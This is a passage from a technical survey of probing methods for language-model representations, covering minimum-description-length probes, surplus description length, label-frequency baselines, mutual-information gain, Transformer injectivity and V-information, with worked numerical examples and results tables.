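Error rates also show the effect of training in these results, which Voita and Titov present as a case where codelength shows a large difference that accuracy hides. Accuracy favoured the trained network in all fourteen comparisons, and the difference looks small only because most of the scores are near 100%. On layer 1, the untrained network made between 25% and 95% more errors than the trained one, depending on the task, and its online codelength was between 27% and 90% longer. For parts of speech, its error rate was nearly double, at 4.3% compared with 2.2%, while its codelength was about 50% longer.

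The only reversal is in the coreference row, where the variational code was shorter for the untrained network than for the trained one. The variational probes scored 90.3% on the trained layer and 90.5% on the untrained one, while a standard probe reached 92.2% on the trained layer. Variational training probably found a poor probe for the trained layer, which would make the upper bound on that layer's codelength loose.

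The two codes also order layers 1 and 2 differently on some tasks. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 of the trained network is worse than layer 1 for all tasks. This holds for the variational code, but the online code is slightly shorter on layer 2 for named entities (26 kbits against 27) and for relations between nouns (8.6 against 8.8). Accuracy is also higher on layer 2 for both tasks. These gaps are too small to be a good basis for ranking the layers.

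When the two codes disagree, the online code is probably safer. Sun et al. and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describe their MDL probes in almost the same words, and both repeat Blier and Ollivier's finding that online codes give tighter bounds.

It also matters whether one compares codelengths or compression. Voita and Titov say that context helps the untrained network at most half as much as the trained one. Their compression figures for parts of speech with the online code fit this claim: 24.5 on layer 0, 38.5 on the untrained layer 1 and 58.8 on the trained layer 1. In bits, however, the untrained layer saved 168 kbits over layer 0 and the trained one saved 270, so the untrained layer achieved 62% of the saving. The two measures differ because compression divides by the codelength, so the same saving in bits raises compression more when the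 codelength is already short.

Pruning the probes did not help distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. For parts of speech on layer 1, the trained network's pruned probe had 878 inputs and hidden layers of 42 and 172 units, while the untrained network's had 876 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 228 units. For constituents on layer 2, the untrained network's probe was slightly smaller.

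### The ranking can change with more data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength depends on how many labels the researcher has. Codelength is the area under the curve of bits per label, so if the curves of two representations cross, it can favour one when there are few labels and the other when there are many.

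Their example uses strings of d random bits. The label is 1 if the number of ones in a fixed, secret subset of the positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is wrong with probability α, and the other is the string itself. A probe given the noisy copy can reach its best performance almost at once. A probe given the string can't predict anything useful until it has seen about d examples, after which it can solve a system of equations for the secret subset and make no more mistakes.

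Suppose d is 100 and α is 0.2. Each label then takes about 0.72 bits with the noisy copy. With the string, the first 100 or so labels take 1 bit each and the rest take almost nothing. After 100 labels, the noisy copy has the shorter code, at 72 bits compared with 100. The totals are equal at about 139 labels, and after 1,000 labels the code is 722 bits with the noisy copy and about 100 with the string.

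Whitney and colleagues then ran Voita and Titov's code on ELMo and the part-of-speech task with datasets of different sizes, averaging over four random samples at each size. The losses and codelengths appear to be in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Labels and measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 labels, final loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 labels, codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
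| 474,838 labels, final loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 labels, codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

The layer that codelength ranks first can depend on the amount of data. In the ELMo experiment, codelength ranks layer 0 first with 461 labels, even though that layer's vectors contain nothing about the surrounding sentence. With 474,838 labels, layer 1 is far ahead. Whitney and colleagues criticize the final loss for the same dependence, and on a task with handwritten digits, the representation with the lowest final loss did change as the data grew. In the ELMo experiment, however, layer 1 had the lowest final loss at both sizes, though by only 0.01 at the smaller one. Codelength's ranking takes more data to change because codelength includes every bad prediction from the early blocks.

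This doesn't overturn Voita and Titov's ranking of layers on the Penn Treebank, where the dataset is large, but it is more worrying for properties with little annotated text. Their relation task had 19 classes and only 6,851 training labels. With a first block of 0.1%, the first probe would have learned from about seven examples.

### Surplus description length

To remove the dependence on n, Whitney and colleagues ask how much it costs to learn a probe that is good enough. The researcher first chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. If L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i labels, the surplus description length is

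SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i from 1 to infinity

The sum includes only the loss above ε, so it stops growing once the probe's loss falls to ε, provided that more data never increases its loss. A second measure, the ε sample complexity, is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

We can apply both to the invented layers A and B from the worked example of the online code, which had codelengths of 600 and 800 bits for 1,000 labels. Both layers end at 0.3 bits per label. If we set ε to 0.3, we subtract 0.3 bits from the codelength of each label, which leaves a surplus of 300 bits for layer A and 500 for layer B. If we then add 9,000 labels that still take 0.3 bits each on both layers, the codelengths rise to 3,300 and 3,500 bits. The layers now look almost the same by codelength, but their surpluses are still 300 and 500 bits.

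Sample complexity is a cruder measure. At ε = 0.3, both layers need 400 labels, so it doesn't separate them. At ε = 0.6, layer A needs 200 labels and layer B needs 400.

For ELMo, Whitney and colleagues set the target ε to 0.1 nats. With the large dataset, the surplus was 2,765 nats on layer 1 and 7,070 on layer 2. Layer 2's surplus was 2.6 times layer 1's, but its codelength was only 1.24 times as long. Layer 0 never reached the target, so they could report only that its surplus was more than 40,883 nats. Layer 1 first met the target at 237,967 labels and layer 2 at 474,838, but they tried only certain dataset sizes, so fewer labels might have been enough. With 461 labels no layer reached the target, and the method gave only lower bounds, which seems more appropriate than picking a winner from so small a dataset.

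The researcher still has to choose ε, which can also change the ranking. In the example with secret positions, the noisy copy wins easily if ε is 0.8 bits but can never reach the target if ε is 0.7. If no probe can reach ε, the surplus is infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε, which guarantees that the target is attainable, at least from the raw data. An advantage of choosing a target is that everyone can see the choice, whereas n often depends on how much data the annotators had time to label.

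Surplus description length also depends on the probe. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures depend on the training algorithm and the probe's architecture, and suggest combining several algorithms in future work.

### Skewed labels compress by themselves

Compression has the separate weakness that its baseline, the uniform code, ignores how common each label is.

If 90% of 10,000 binary labels are "no", the uniform code still takes 10,000 bits. Alice could ignore the vectors and encode the labels using only their frequencies, which takes 0.469 bits per label, or 4,690 bits in total. This gives a compression of 1/0.469 = 2.13 without using the representation at all. If a probe brings the total down to 4,000 bits, the compression is 2.5, but using the vectors has saved only 690 bits. If the two labels were equally common, the same compression of 2.5 would mean that using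 the vectors had saved 6,000 bits.

Using the label-frequency code as the baseline fixes this. This code, which Voita and Titov mention in passing, takes n H(Y) bits, where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels. A representation that contains nothing about the labels then has a compression of at most about 1, and the probe above has 4,690/4,000 = 1.17. Strictly, Alice must also send Bob the label frequencies, but for the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank this takes roughly 440 bits, which is negligible next to codelengths of 85,000 bits or more.

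Real probing data can be skewed too. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reports that 78.33% of the labels in the coreference test set are negative. If the training set has the same proportions, the label frequencies alone give a compression of 1.33. Measured against that baseline, the online compression of 4.0 that Voita and Titov report for layer 1 would fall to 3.0.

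The baseline affects comparisons between tasks, but not rankings of one model's layers on one set of labels, where it is the same for every layer. On layer 1 of ELMo, online compression was 58.8 for parts of speech and 4.0 for coreference, but the uniform code starts at 5.58 bits per label for the 48 part-of-speech tags and at 1 bit for coreference's yes-or-no labels. One can't infer from these ratios that ELMo encodes parts of speech fifteen times better than coreference.

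### Different models with the same codelength

Codelength can also fail to separate models that clearly differ in quality. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models need to learn linguistic structure to do well at their training task. One of their models was CoVe, a two-layer LSTM encoder from an English-to-German translation system. They repeatedly removed some of its weights, reset the others to their starting values and retrained it, producing a series of models with the same architecture but increasingly poor translations.

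Over the whole series, worse translation went with worse probing scores. Among the better models, however, when Nikoulina and colleagues fitted a line to the scores for each of four ordinary probing tasks, no slope differed significantly from zero (p-values from 0.16 to 0.73). They then computed online codelengths for constituents, hoping that a measure of effort would be more sensitive. Instead, the range with no detectable relation widened, and models with translation losses anywhere from 1.9 to 2.5 had indistinguishable codelengths. If these losses are in nats, as is usual, the perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) rises from about 7 to 12 over this range.

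Nikoulina and colleagues suggest that the best models contain more information than the probe needs, so losing some of it does no harm. The design may also have contributed, because the vectors they probed included a copy of the original word vectors, which they never pruned, so part of the input was identical in every model. A codelength concerns only one property, and two translation models can differ a great deal while making noun phrases equally easy to recognise. Equal codelengths are therefore not evidence that two models encode equally much about language.

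They used ordinary probing scores for their main experiments, partly because a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues had found the same trends with ordinary probes and with MDL in RoBERTa models (a variant of BERT) trained on different amounts of text. They also note that MDL requires categorical labels, so they couldn't apply it directly to a probe that predicts distances between words in a parse tree.

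### Words the probe has seen before

Ray Choudhury and Kalra traced the problem to the data rather than the score. They examined 17 edge-probing datasets for ten tasks and found that many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can label them from memory. By their count, exact memorisation correctly labels 97.1% of the test words in the Penn Treebank, 70.5% of the named entities in the OntoNotes corpus and 3.4% of the relations between nouns.

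The first figure looks too high to be the accuracy of a real look-up table. Zhang and Bowman's table reached 89.9%, and Voita and Titov's probe reached only 93.7% from layer-0 vectors, which identify the word. The figure may instead be the share of test words that occur in the training data with the same tag. If so, removing them leaves mostly new words and words with a tag they didn't have in training, which are the hardest cases for a probe that memorises.

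Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these repeated items from the test sets and compared the top layers of BERT and RoBERTa with those of randomly initialised copies. They trained both a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. On part-of-speech tagging with the Penn Treebank, the linear probe scored 83.3% on BERT and 24.8% on the random copy, while the MLP scored 84.3% and 48.8%. They conclude that without the repeated items, ordinary accuracy separates trained from random networks, so information-theoretic probes may not be necessary.

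The repetition seems to explain only part of the problem. Judging by the reported percentage drops, the MLP scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on the random copy before filtering. That 14-point gap was already large, and it grew to 35 points after filtering. On one task, the filtered data didn't help. A linear probe that had to decide whether two words of the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked scored 63.9% on RoBERTa and 64.2% on the random copy. The MLP scored 86.2% and 81.2%, so the result still depended on the choice of probe.

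They also argue against MDL probes on theoretical grounds. By the formula (d/2) log₂ n, the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends only on its number of parameters d and the number of labels n. Both are the same for a trained and a random network, so codelength should give no information about the representation beyond how well the probe fits.

Voita and Titov's results count against this. Their smallest probe, with one hidden layer of 50 units, has about 53,000 weights, and the formula predicts about 518 kbits for the weights alone. The entire online codelength on layer 1 was 90 kbits for real tags and 790 kbits for random tags, with the same probe and the same number of labels. Even a million labels are evidently too few for the formula to apply to such a probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also say that their paper is not a general criticism of MDL probing.

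Repeated words still affect codelength. Each block of the online code contains many words whose tags Alice has already sent, and a probe that recognises these words needs fewer bits to encode their tags. But the online codelength is a sum over individual labels, so a researcher could count the bits for words from earlier blocks separately from the bits for new words. That would make it easy to spot a layer that helped only with repeated words.

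### What to report with a codelength

A codelength is hard to use without the choices behind it. A sound report should state:

- the number of labels, the number of classes and how common each class is, so that readers can compute both the uniform and the label-frequency baseline;
- the code, with the block endpoints for an online code or the prior for a variational one;
- the probe's architecture, its optimiser and the rule for stopping training;
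- the total in bits as well as the compression, with the direction of the ratio;
- the spread over several random seeds and several orders of the data;
- the same figures for layer 0 and for an untrained network or a control task;
- the share of labels that belong to words the probe has already seen.

For an online code, the most useful addition is the loss on each block. Readers can use these losses to estimate what the codelength would have been with less data, check whether the curves for two layers cross, and estimate the surplus description length for any ε the probe reached.

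For layer 1 of ELMo, Voita and Titov report an online codelength of 96 kbits for 950,028 labels in 45 classes, using eleven blocks and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. This is 0.10 bits per label, against 5.49 for the uniform code. Their tables don't give the entropy of the tags, so a reader can't tell how much of that saving comes from ELMo and how much from some tags being more common than others.

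## What follows if probing means estimating mutual information?

Codelength depends on how many labels Alice has to send and on how quickly a probe learns from them. Pimentel and colleagues wanted a quantity that depends on neither. They proposed that probing should estimate I(T;R), the number of bits by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T. Its value depends only on the language, the model and the layer. They concluded from this definition that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large, and that they would learn nothing about the model from a perfect probe.

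### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from the label entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information. To derive it, we split the loss on one labelled vector into two parts, where q is the probe's probability for the label and p is the true one:

−log₂ q(t|r) = −log₂ p(t|r) + log₂ (p(t|r)/q(t|r))

If we average over vectors and labels as they occur in the language, the left side becomes the cross-entropy H_q(T|R). The first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy H(T|R), and the second becomes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q. Subtracting everything from H(T) gives

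H(T) − H_q(T|R) = I(T;R) − KL(p‖q)

The divergence, which is never negative, is exactly the gap between the bound and the mutual information.

For a given representation, H(T) and I(T;R) are constants, so if one probe's cross-entropy is 0.1 bits lower than another's, its bound is 0.1 bits closer to the true mutual information. The equation doesn't include the number of weights, so Pimentel and colleagues reject the usual preference for simple probes and write that "bigger probes are better". A bigger probe is better only if it performs better on new text. A large probe that memorises its training labels can have a high cross-entropy on the test set, and then a smaller probe gives the better bound.

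The equation also explains why they see a false dichotomy in Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. A probe learns the task by bringing q closer to p, and the information in the vectors limits how far this can lower its cross-entropy. If the vectors were random noise, no probe could get its expected cross-entropy on new text below H(T).

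Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

They argue that a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from low divergence, and that these correspond to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. The algebra is right, but a low divergence can't make up for missing information. If H(T) is 3.6 bits and the vectors carry 1 bit about the labels, no probe can achieve a cross-entropy below 2.6 bits.

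The distinction between the information a representation carries and the information a probe recovers is more useful for comparing two representations. Suppose H(T) is 3.6 bits and the probes on two layers both have a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, so both estimate 3.1 bits of information. One layer may carry 3.1 bits and have a perfect probe, while the other carries 3.4 bits and has a probe that misses 0.3 of them. We can't measure what a probe misses separately from what its layer lacks, so equal scores don't show that the layers carry equal information.

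### Control functions and gain

Much of the information in a vector may come simply from the identity of the word. To separate this part, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions, which take a representation and remove some of its information. Theirs work in two steps. A function called id maps the vector back to the word it stands for, and a look-up table then gives that word a vector that is the same in every sentence. The result for "love" is therefore the same whether it is a noun or a verb. (The function id exists only if no two words ever share a vector, an assumption we will come back to.)

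The gain is the information lost by applying the control function c:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The gain over a control function can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality. In the toy corpus, merging four kinds of vector into two cut the information from 0.639 bits to 0.531, so the gain over that control is 0.108 bits.

Gain is also a conditional mutual information, meaning the information that R provides about T to someone who already knows c(R). To see this, apply the chain rule to the information that R and c(R) provide together:

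I(T; R, c(R)) = I(T; c(R)) + I(T; R | c(R))

Because c(R) is a function of R, the pair carries no more information about T than R alone, so the left side equals I(T;R). Subtracting I(T;c(R)) from both sides gives G = I(T; R | c(R)). When the control is the word, gain measures how much information the vector adds about T once the word is known.

Researchers estimate the gain with two probes, one trained on R and the other on c(R), and subtract their cross-entropies. Each probe has its own divergence from the truth, KL₁ for the representation and KL₂ for the control, so the estimate is

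Ĝ = H_q₂(T|c(R)) − H_q₁(T|R) = G − KL₁ + KL₂

The true gain lies between Ĝ − KL₂ and Ĝ + KL₁. Pimentel and colleagues therefore choose the two probes separately and make each as good as they can. A weak probe on the control would make the representation look better than it is.

### Changing the vectors or changing the labels

A control function changes the vectors and keeps the real labels, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the vectors and changes the labels. Pimentel and colleagues think the control task is the wrong kind of baseline. It gives each word one fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes context useful, so no probe can do better than a look-up table that assigns the most common tag to new words.

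Pimentel and colleagues also ask why researchers should penalise a probe for memorising, since learning a language involves memorising its words. This objection is convincing if the aim is to measure all the information in a vector. But Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a vector represents the part of speech as such, and a probe that recognises words and recalls their tags is a problem for that question. Gain addresses this problem by subtracting the information that the word provides.

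The two sides also interpret the same results differently. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe often mislabelled words ending in -s as plural proper nouns, and they took this as a sign that it misrepresented what the model had learned. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall. An MLP probe also scored no better on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network, while a linear probe did find a difference. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the MLP was still too weak, and that the linear result shows only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo.

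Zhu and Rudzicz compared the two kinds of control formally by measuring both in cross-entropy. Call the random label T′ and the divergence of its probe KL′. The cross-entropy on the control task minus that on the real task is

[H(T′) − I(T′;R) + KL′] − [H(T) − I(T;R) + KL]

If the random labels are independent of the vectors, I(T′;R) is zero. The two entropies are constants, which leaves I(T;R) − KL + KL′ plus a constant. The estimated gain has the same form, a quantity of interest minus one divergence plus another. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two controls are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

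This condition rules out the controls that the two earlier papers used. Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend on the word, and the vectors identify the word, so a probe could predict 93% of the tags. Pimentel and colleagues' control function also deliberately keeps the word's identity. If its output were pure noise, the gain would equal I(T;R), and the control would remove nothing from the estimate. The proof therefore covers only idealised versions of both methods.

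To test the equivalence in practice, Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 settings of the probe and its training. They ranked the settings by selectivity and by estimated gain. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 for identical orders, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because rankings by accuracy and by cross-entropy, with the same control, correlated no better (0.06 to 0.18). All of these correlations are weak, possibly because many settings performed almost equally well and chance decided much of their order.

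Both criteria generally favoured smaller probes. This does not refute Pimentel and colleagues' advice, because Zhu and Rudzicz compared real and control probes with the same settings. A setting could therefore rank highly because its control probe did badly.

### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated gains for multilingual BERT, a BERT model trained on many languages, using annotated text from Universal Dependencies. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and evaluated it on the test set.

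They used two word-level baselines. fastText provides a vector for each word that its developers had already trained on a large amount of text. The "one-hot" baseline starts with a random vector for each word and trains it together with the probe. The table gives bits per word, with gains over fastText and their percentage of H(T) in brackets. (Some gains differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

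| Language | Training words | H(T), part of speech | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
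| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
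| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

In English, the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. The fastText probe leaves 0.39 bits, so the fastText vectors carry at least 3.61 − 0.39 = 3.22 bits. BERT's estimated gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy.

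That percentage makes the contribution of context look small because its denominator includes what the word alone already explains. BERT removes about 41% of the 0.39 bits of uncertainty that fastText leaves. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors.

The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. The Tamil estimate was −0.11, although the true gain can't be below zero. The formula for Ĝ shows how this can happen. If the true gain is at least zero and the estimate is −0.11, then KL₁ must exceed KL₂ by at least 0.11 bits. In other words, the BERT probe was further from the best possible probe for its vectors than the fastText probe was for its own. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data, from which a probe has to learn how to use each kind of vector. But the amount of data doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Finnish has 162,584 training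 words and a negative estimate, while Marathi has 2,997 and a positive one. (With only 412 test words, the Marathi figure is also quite uncertain.)

The positive estimates contain the same kind of error, as the one-hot baseline shows. If no two words share a vector, fastText and one-hot vectors carry the same information, the identity of the word, so the true gain over either must be the same. The estimated gain in English was 0.41 bits over one-hot vectors but 0.16 over fastText, and in Tamil it was 0.99 over one-hot vectors but −0.11 over fastText. The gap of 1.1 bits in Tamil comes entirely from how well the probes could use the two baselines. A one-hot vector for a word that never occurred in training is still random, whereas fastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, so a new word's vector resembles those of related words that the probe has seen.

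The true gain is also limited because context can only remove the uncertainty left once the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this remaining uncertainty by counting how often each word had each tag, and got 0.26 bits for English, 0.09 for Tamil and 0.08 for Turkish. They warn that such counts underestimate entropy when many words are rare. Still, the counts support the conclusion that most words are not very ambiguous and that parts of speech are a poor test of what a contextual model adds. The estimated gain of 0.41 bits over one-hot vectors in English is probably too high.

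Dependency labels depend more on the sentence. Here the probe received the vectors of a word and of the word it depends on, and predicted the relation between them. BERT had a positive gain over fastText in every language. The gain was largest in English, where cross-entropy fell from 1.00 to 0.45 bits and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Pimentel and colleagues summarise this as BERT containing at most 12% more information than the baseline, but the 12.2% is the gain divided by the label entropy of 4.48 bits. BERT's estimated 4.03 bits are about 16% more than fastText's 3.48 bits.

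### The sentence contains the same information

Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's layers add no information to what the sentence already contains, even when the gains are this large. Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that the model computes for its tokens. The proof assumes that no two sentences give the same BERT(S).

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and, once trained, uses no randomness. By the data-processing inequality, I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)).
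2. Since no two sentences share a sequence of vectors, there is an inverse function that recovers the sentence. Applying the data-processing inequality to this function gives I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S).
3. Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal.

BERT's representation of a sentence contains no more information about the tags than the sentence itself, even though BERT has learned about language from a huge amount of text. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn about the tags if they already knew the true probability of every tag given every sentence, so making the grammar more obvious doesn't add information. A sentence encrypted with a fixed key would carry exactly as much information about the tags as the original, because an ideal reader could decrypt it without effort.

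The proof doesn't use anything specific to BERT. It works for every layer from which one can recover the sentence, including the layers of an untrained network. With perfect probes, the gain over the word W becomes

I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W)

If a model never gives two different inputs the same representation, its gain is the amount that the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's tag. That amount is a fact about the language, so all such models would have the same gain, and a perfect probe would be useless for comparing them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract the information.

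*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which Pimentel co-authored, reports a similar problem in causal abstraction. That method tries to map a network's internal states onto the steps of an algorithm, then tests the map by changing those states. The paper proves that if the maps can be arbitrarily complex, one can map any network onto any algorithm under certain assumptions, including that different inputs have different internal states. On a task about identifying indirect objects, Sutter and colleagues found maps that passed their test with 100% accuracy on language models with random weights.

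### Can two sentences have the same representation?

Pimentel and colleagues justify their assumption by counting. The set of possible sentences is countably infinite, while the set of real-valued vectors is uncountable. They therefore argue that two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector, as they would be if the vectors were drawn at random. This shows that enough vectors exist for every sentence to have its own, but not that a network assigns them that way. For example, a network whose last layer always outputs zeros gives every sentence the same vector, even though just as many vectors are available.

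In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, any two different prompts have different vectors at the last token in a decoder-only Transformer. ("Injective" means that different inputs always have different outputs.) In this type of Transformer, which GPT models use, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

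Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. The usual components of a Transformer are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so this distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. To rule out the first case, they construct one set of weights for which the two vectors differ, for instance by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts disagree. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two vectors equal. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs together. They also show that gradient descent steps can't map a region with volume into a set without volume, so training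 preserves the result.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took ten prompts with very similar vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

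The theorem does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. A similar proof may well be possible, since BERT is built from much the same components, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't give one.

It also treats weights and vectors as real numbers with unlimited precision. Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore precision too, but Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, stress that real Transformers use finitely many bits. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, less than a thirtieth of the longest prompt the model accepts, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a last-token vector.

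Experiments suggest that such collisions are very rare at normal precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to every layer and tested Llama-3 and Qwen models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. He found no collisions with 16-bit numbers or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per coordinate. After rounding to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

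His paper also gives a simple condition that guarantees rounding causes no collisions. The gap δ between the allowed values of a coordinate has to be less than m/√d, where d is the number of coordinates and m is the smallest distance between any two vectors. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d·δ/2. Under this condition each vector moves by less than m/2, so no two can merge. For this model √d is 64, so δ has to be less than m/64.

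Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and the smallest distances even grew. This doesn't contradict von Strauss's result, because he rounded the vectors rather than the weights, and a model with coarse weights can still compute finely graded vectors.

A few collisions would hardly affect the equal-information theorem. Information about the tag can only disappear when two sentences share a representation, and each such sentence loses at most log₂ K bits for K possible tags. If this happened for one sentence in a million, the average loss with 45 tags would be at most 5.5 millionths of a bit. The practical difficulty is that two sentences can have nearly identical vectors, and a trained probe might never learn to use a difference of 0.001 that an ideal reader would notice.

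Nikolaou and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion than Pimentel and colleagues from nearly the same fact. They write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing", and regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing. Injectivity does rule out missing information as the reason a probe fails, at least when the probe sees a vector that depends on the whole input. But their theorem also holds for a newly initialised model, so it is not evidence that training made a layer represent syntax.

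### One vector or the whole sequence

The equal-information theorem compares a sentence with all of its vectors together, while a probe for parts of speech usually takes only one as input. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts also uses all the vectors of a layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the vector at that position, then repeats this for each later token. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone.

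A single token's vector can gain information from one layer to the next. In BERT's layer 0, "love" has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", so nobody could tell from it whether the word is a noun or a verb. In layer 1, after attention, the two vectors can differ. The data-processing inequality allows this because the layer-1 vector for "love" is a function of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence. The neighbouring vectors already contained the information, so the total for the sentence hasn't changed.

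Pimentel and colleagues assume that every vector is unique across all sentences and positions, so that one token's vector is enough to recover the whole sentence. This can't be true of layer 0, but it is plausible for BERT's later layers, where every token can attend to every other. If it holds from layer 1 onwards, each token's vector carries the same information about its tag in all of those layers.

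In a decoder-only model, the assumption fails for most tokens at every depth. "Love" is the first word of both "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", and it can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is identical in both sentences at every layer. As von Strauss points out, only the last token's vector depends on the full prompt. A probe on an earlier token can predict its part of speech only from the words up to that point, so even a perfect probe on "love" couldn't distinguish the noun in the first sentence from the verb in the second.

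## If no layer adds information, what differs between layers?

A layer profile plots the measurement of one property across all layers of a model. If every token's vector identifies its whole sentence from layer 1 onwards, a profile of true mutual information would rise between layers 0 and 1 and then stay flat through the last layer, in both trained and untrained networks.

Probing results vary by layer. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for 17 coarse part-of-speech tags on every layer of RoBERTa-base, a Transformer with twelve layers above its word embeddings. The remaining uncertainty about the tag fell from 0.336 bits at layer 0 to 0.145 at layer 1 and 0.117 at layer 4, then rose to 0.161 at layer 12. If the upper layers still contain all the information, it must be harder to extract with a linear probe. Researchers usually call this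 varying property extractability, meaning how little data or probe complexity it takes to predict a property from a representation. They have defined it in several ways, which differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set of predictors, V. This set might contain all linear probes, or all MLPs with one hidden layer. For a label T and a representation R,

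H_V(T|R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Here f[R](T) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the true label after seeing the vector, and H_V(T) is the best loss that predictors in V can achieve without seeing it. Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because a probe may approach the best loss without reaching it. V must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This ensures that V-information is never negative.

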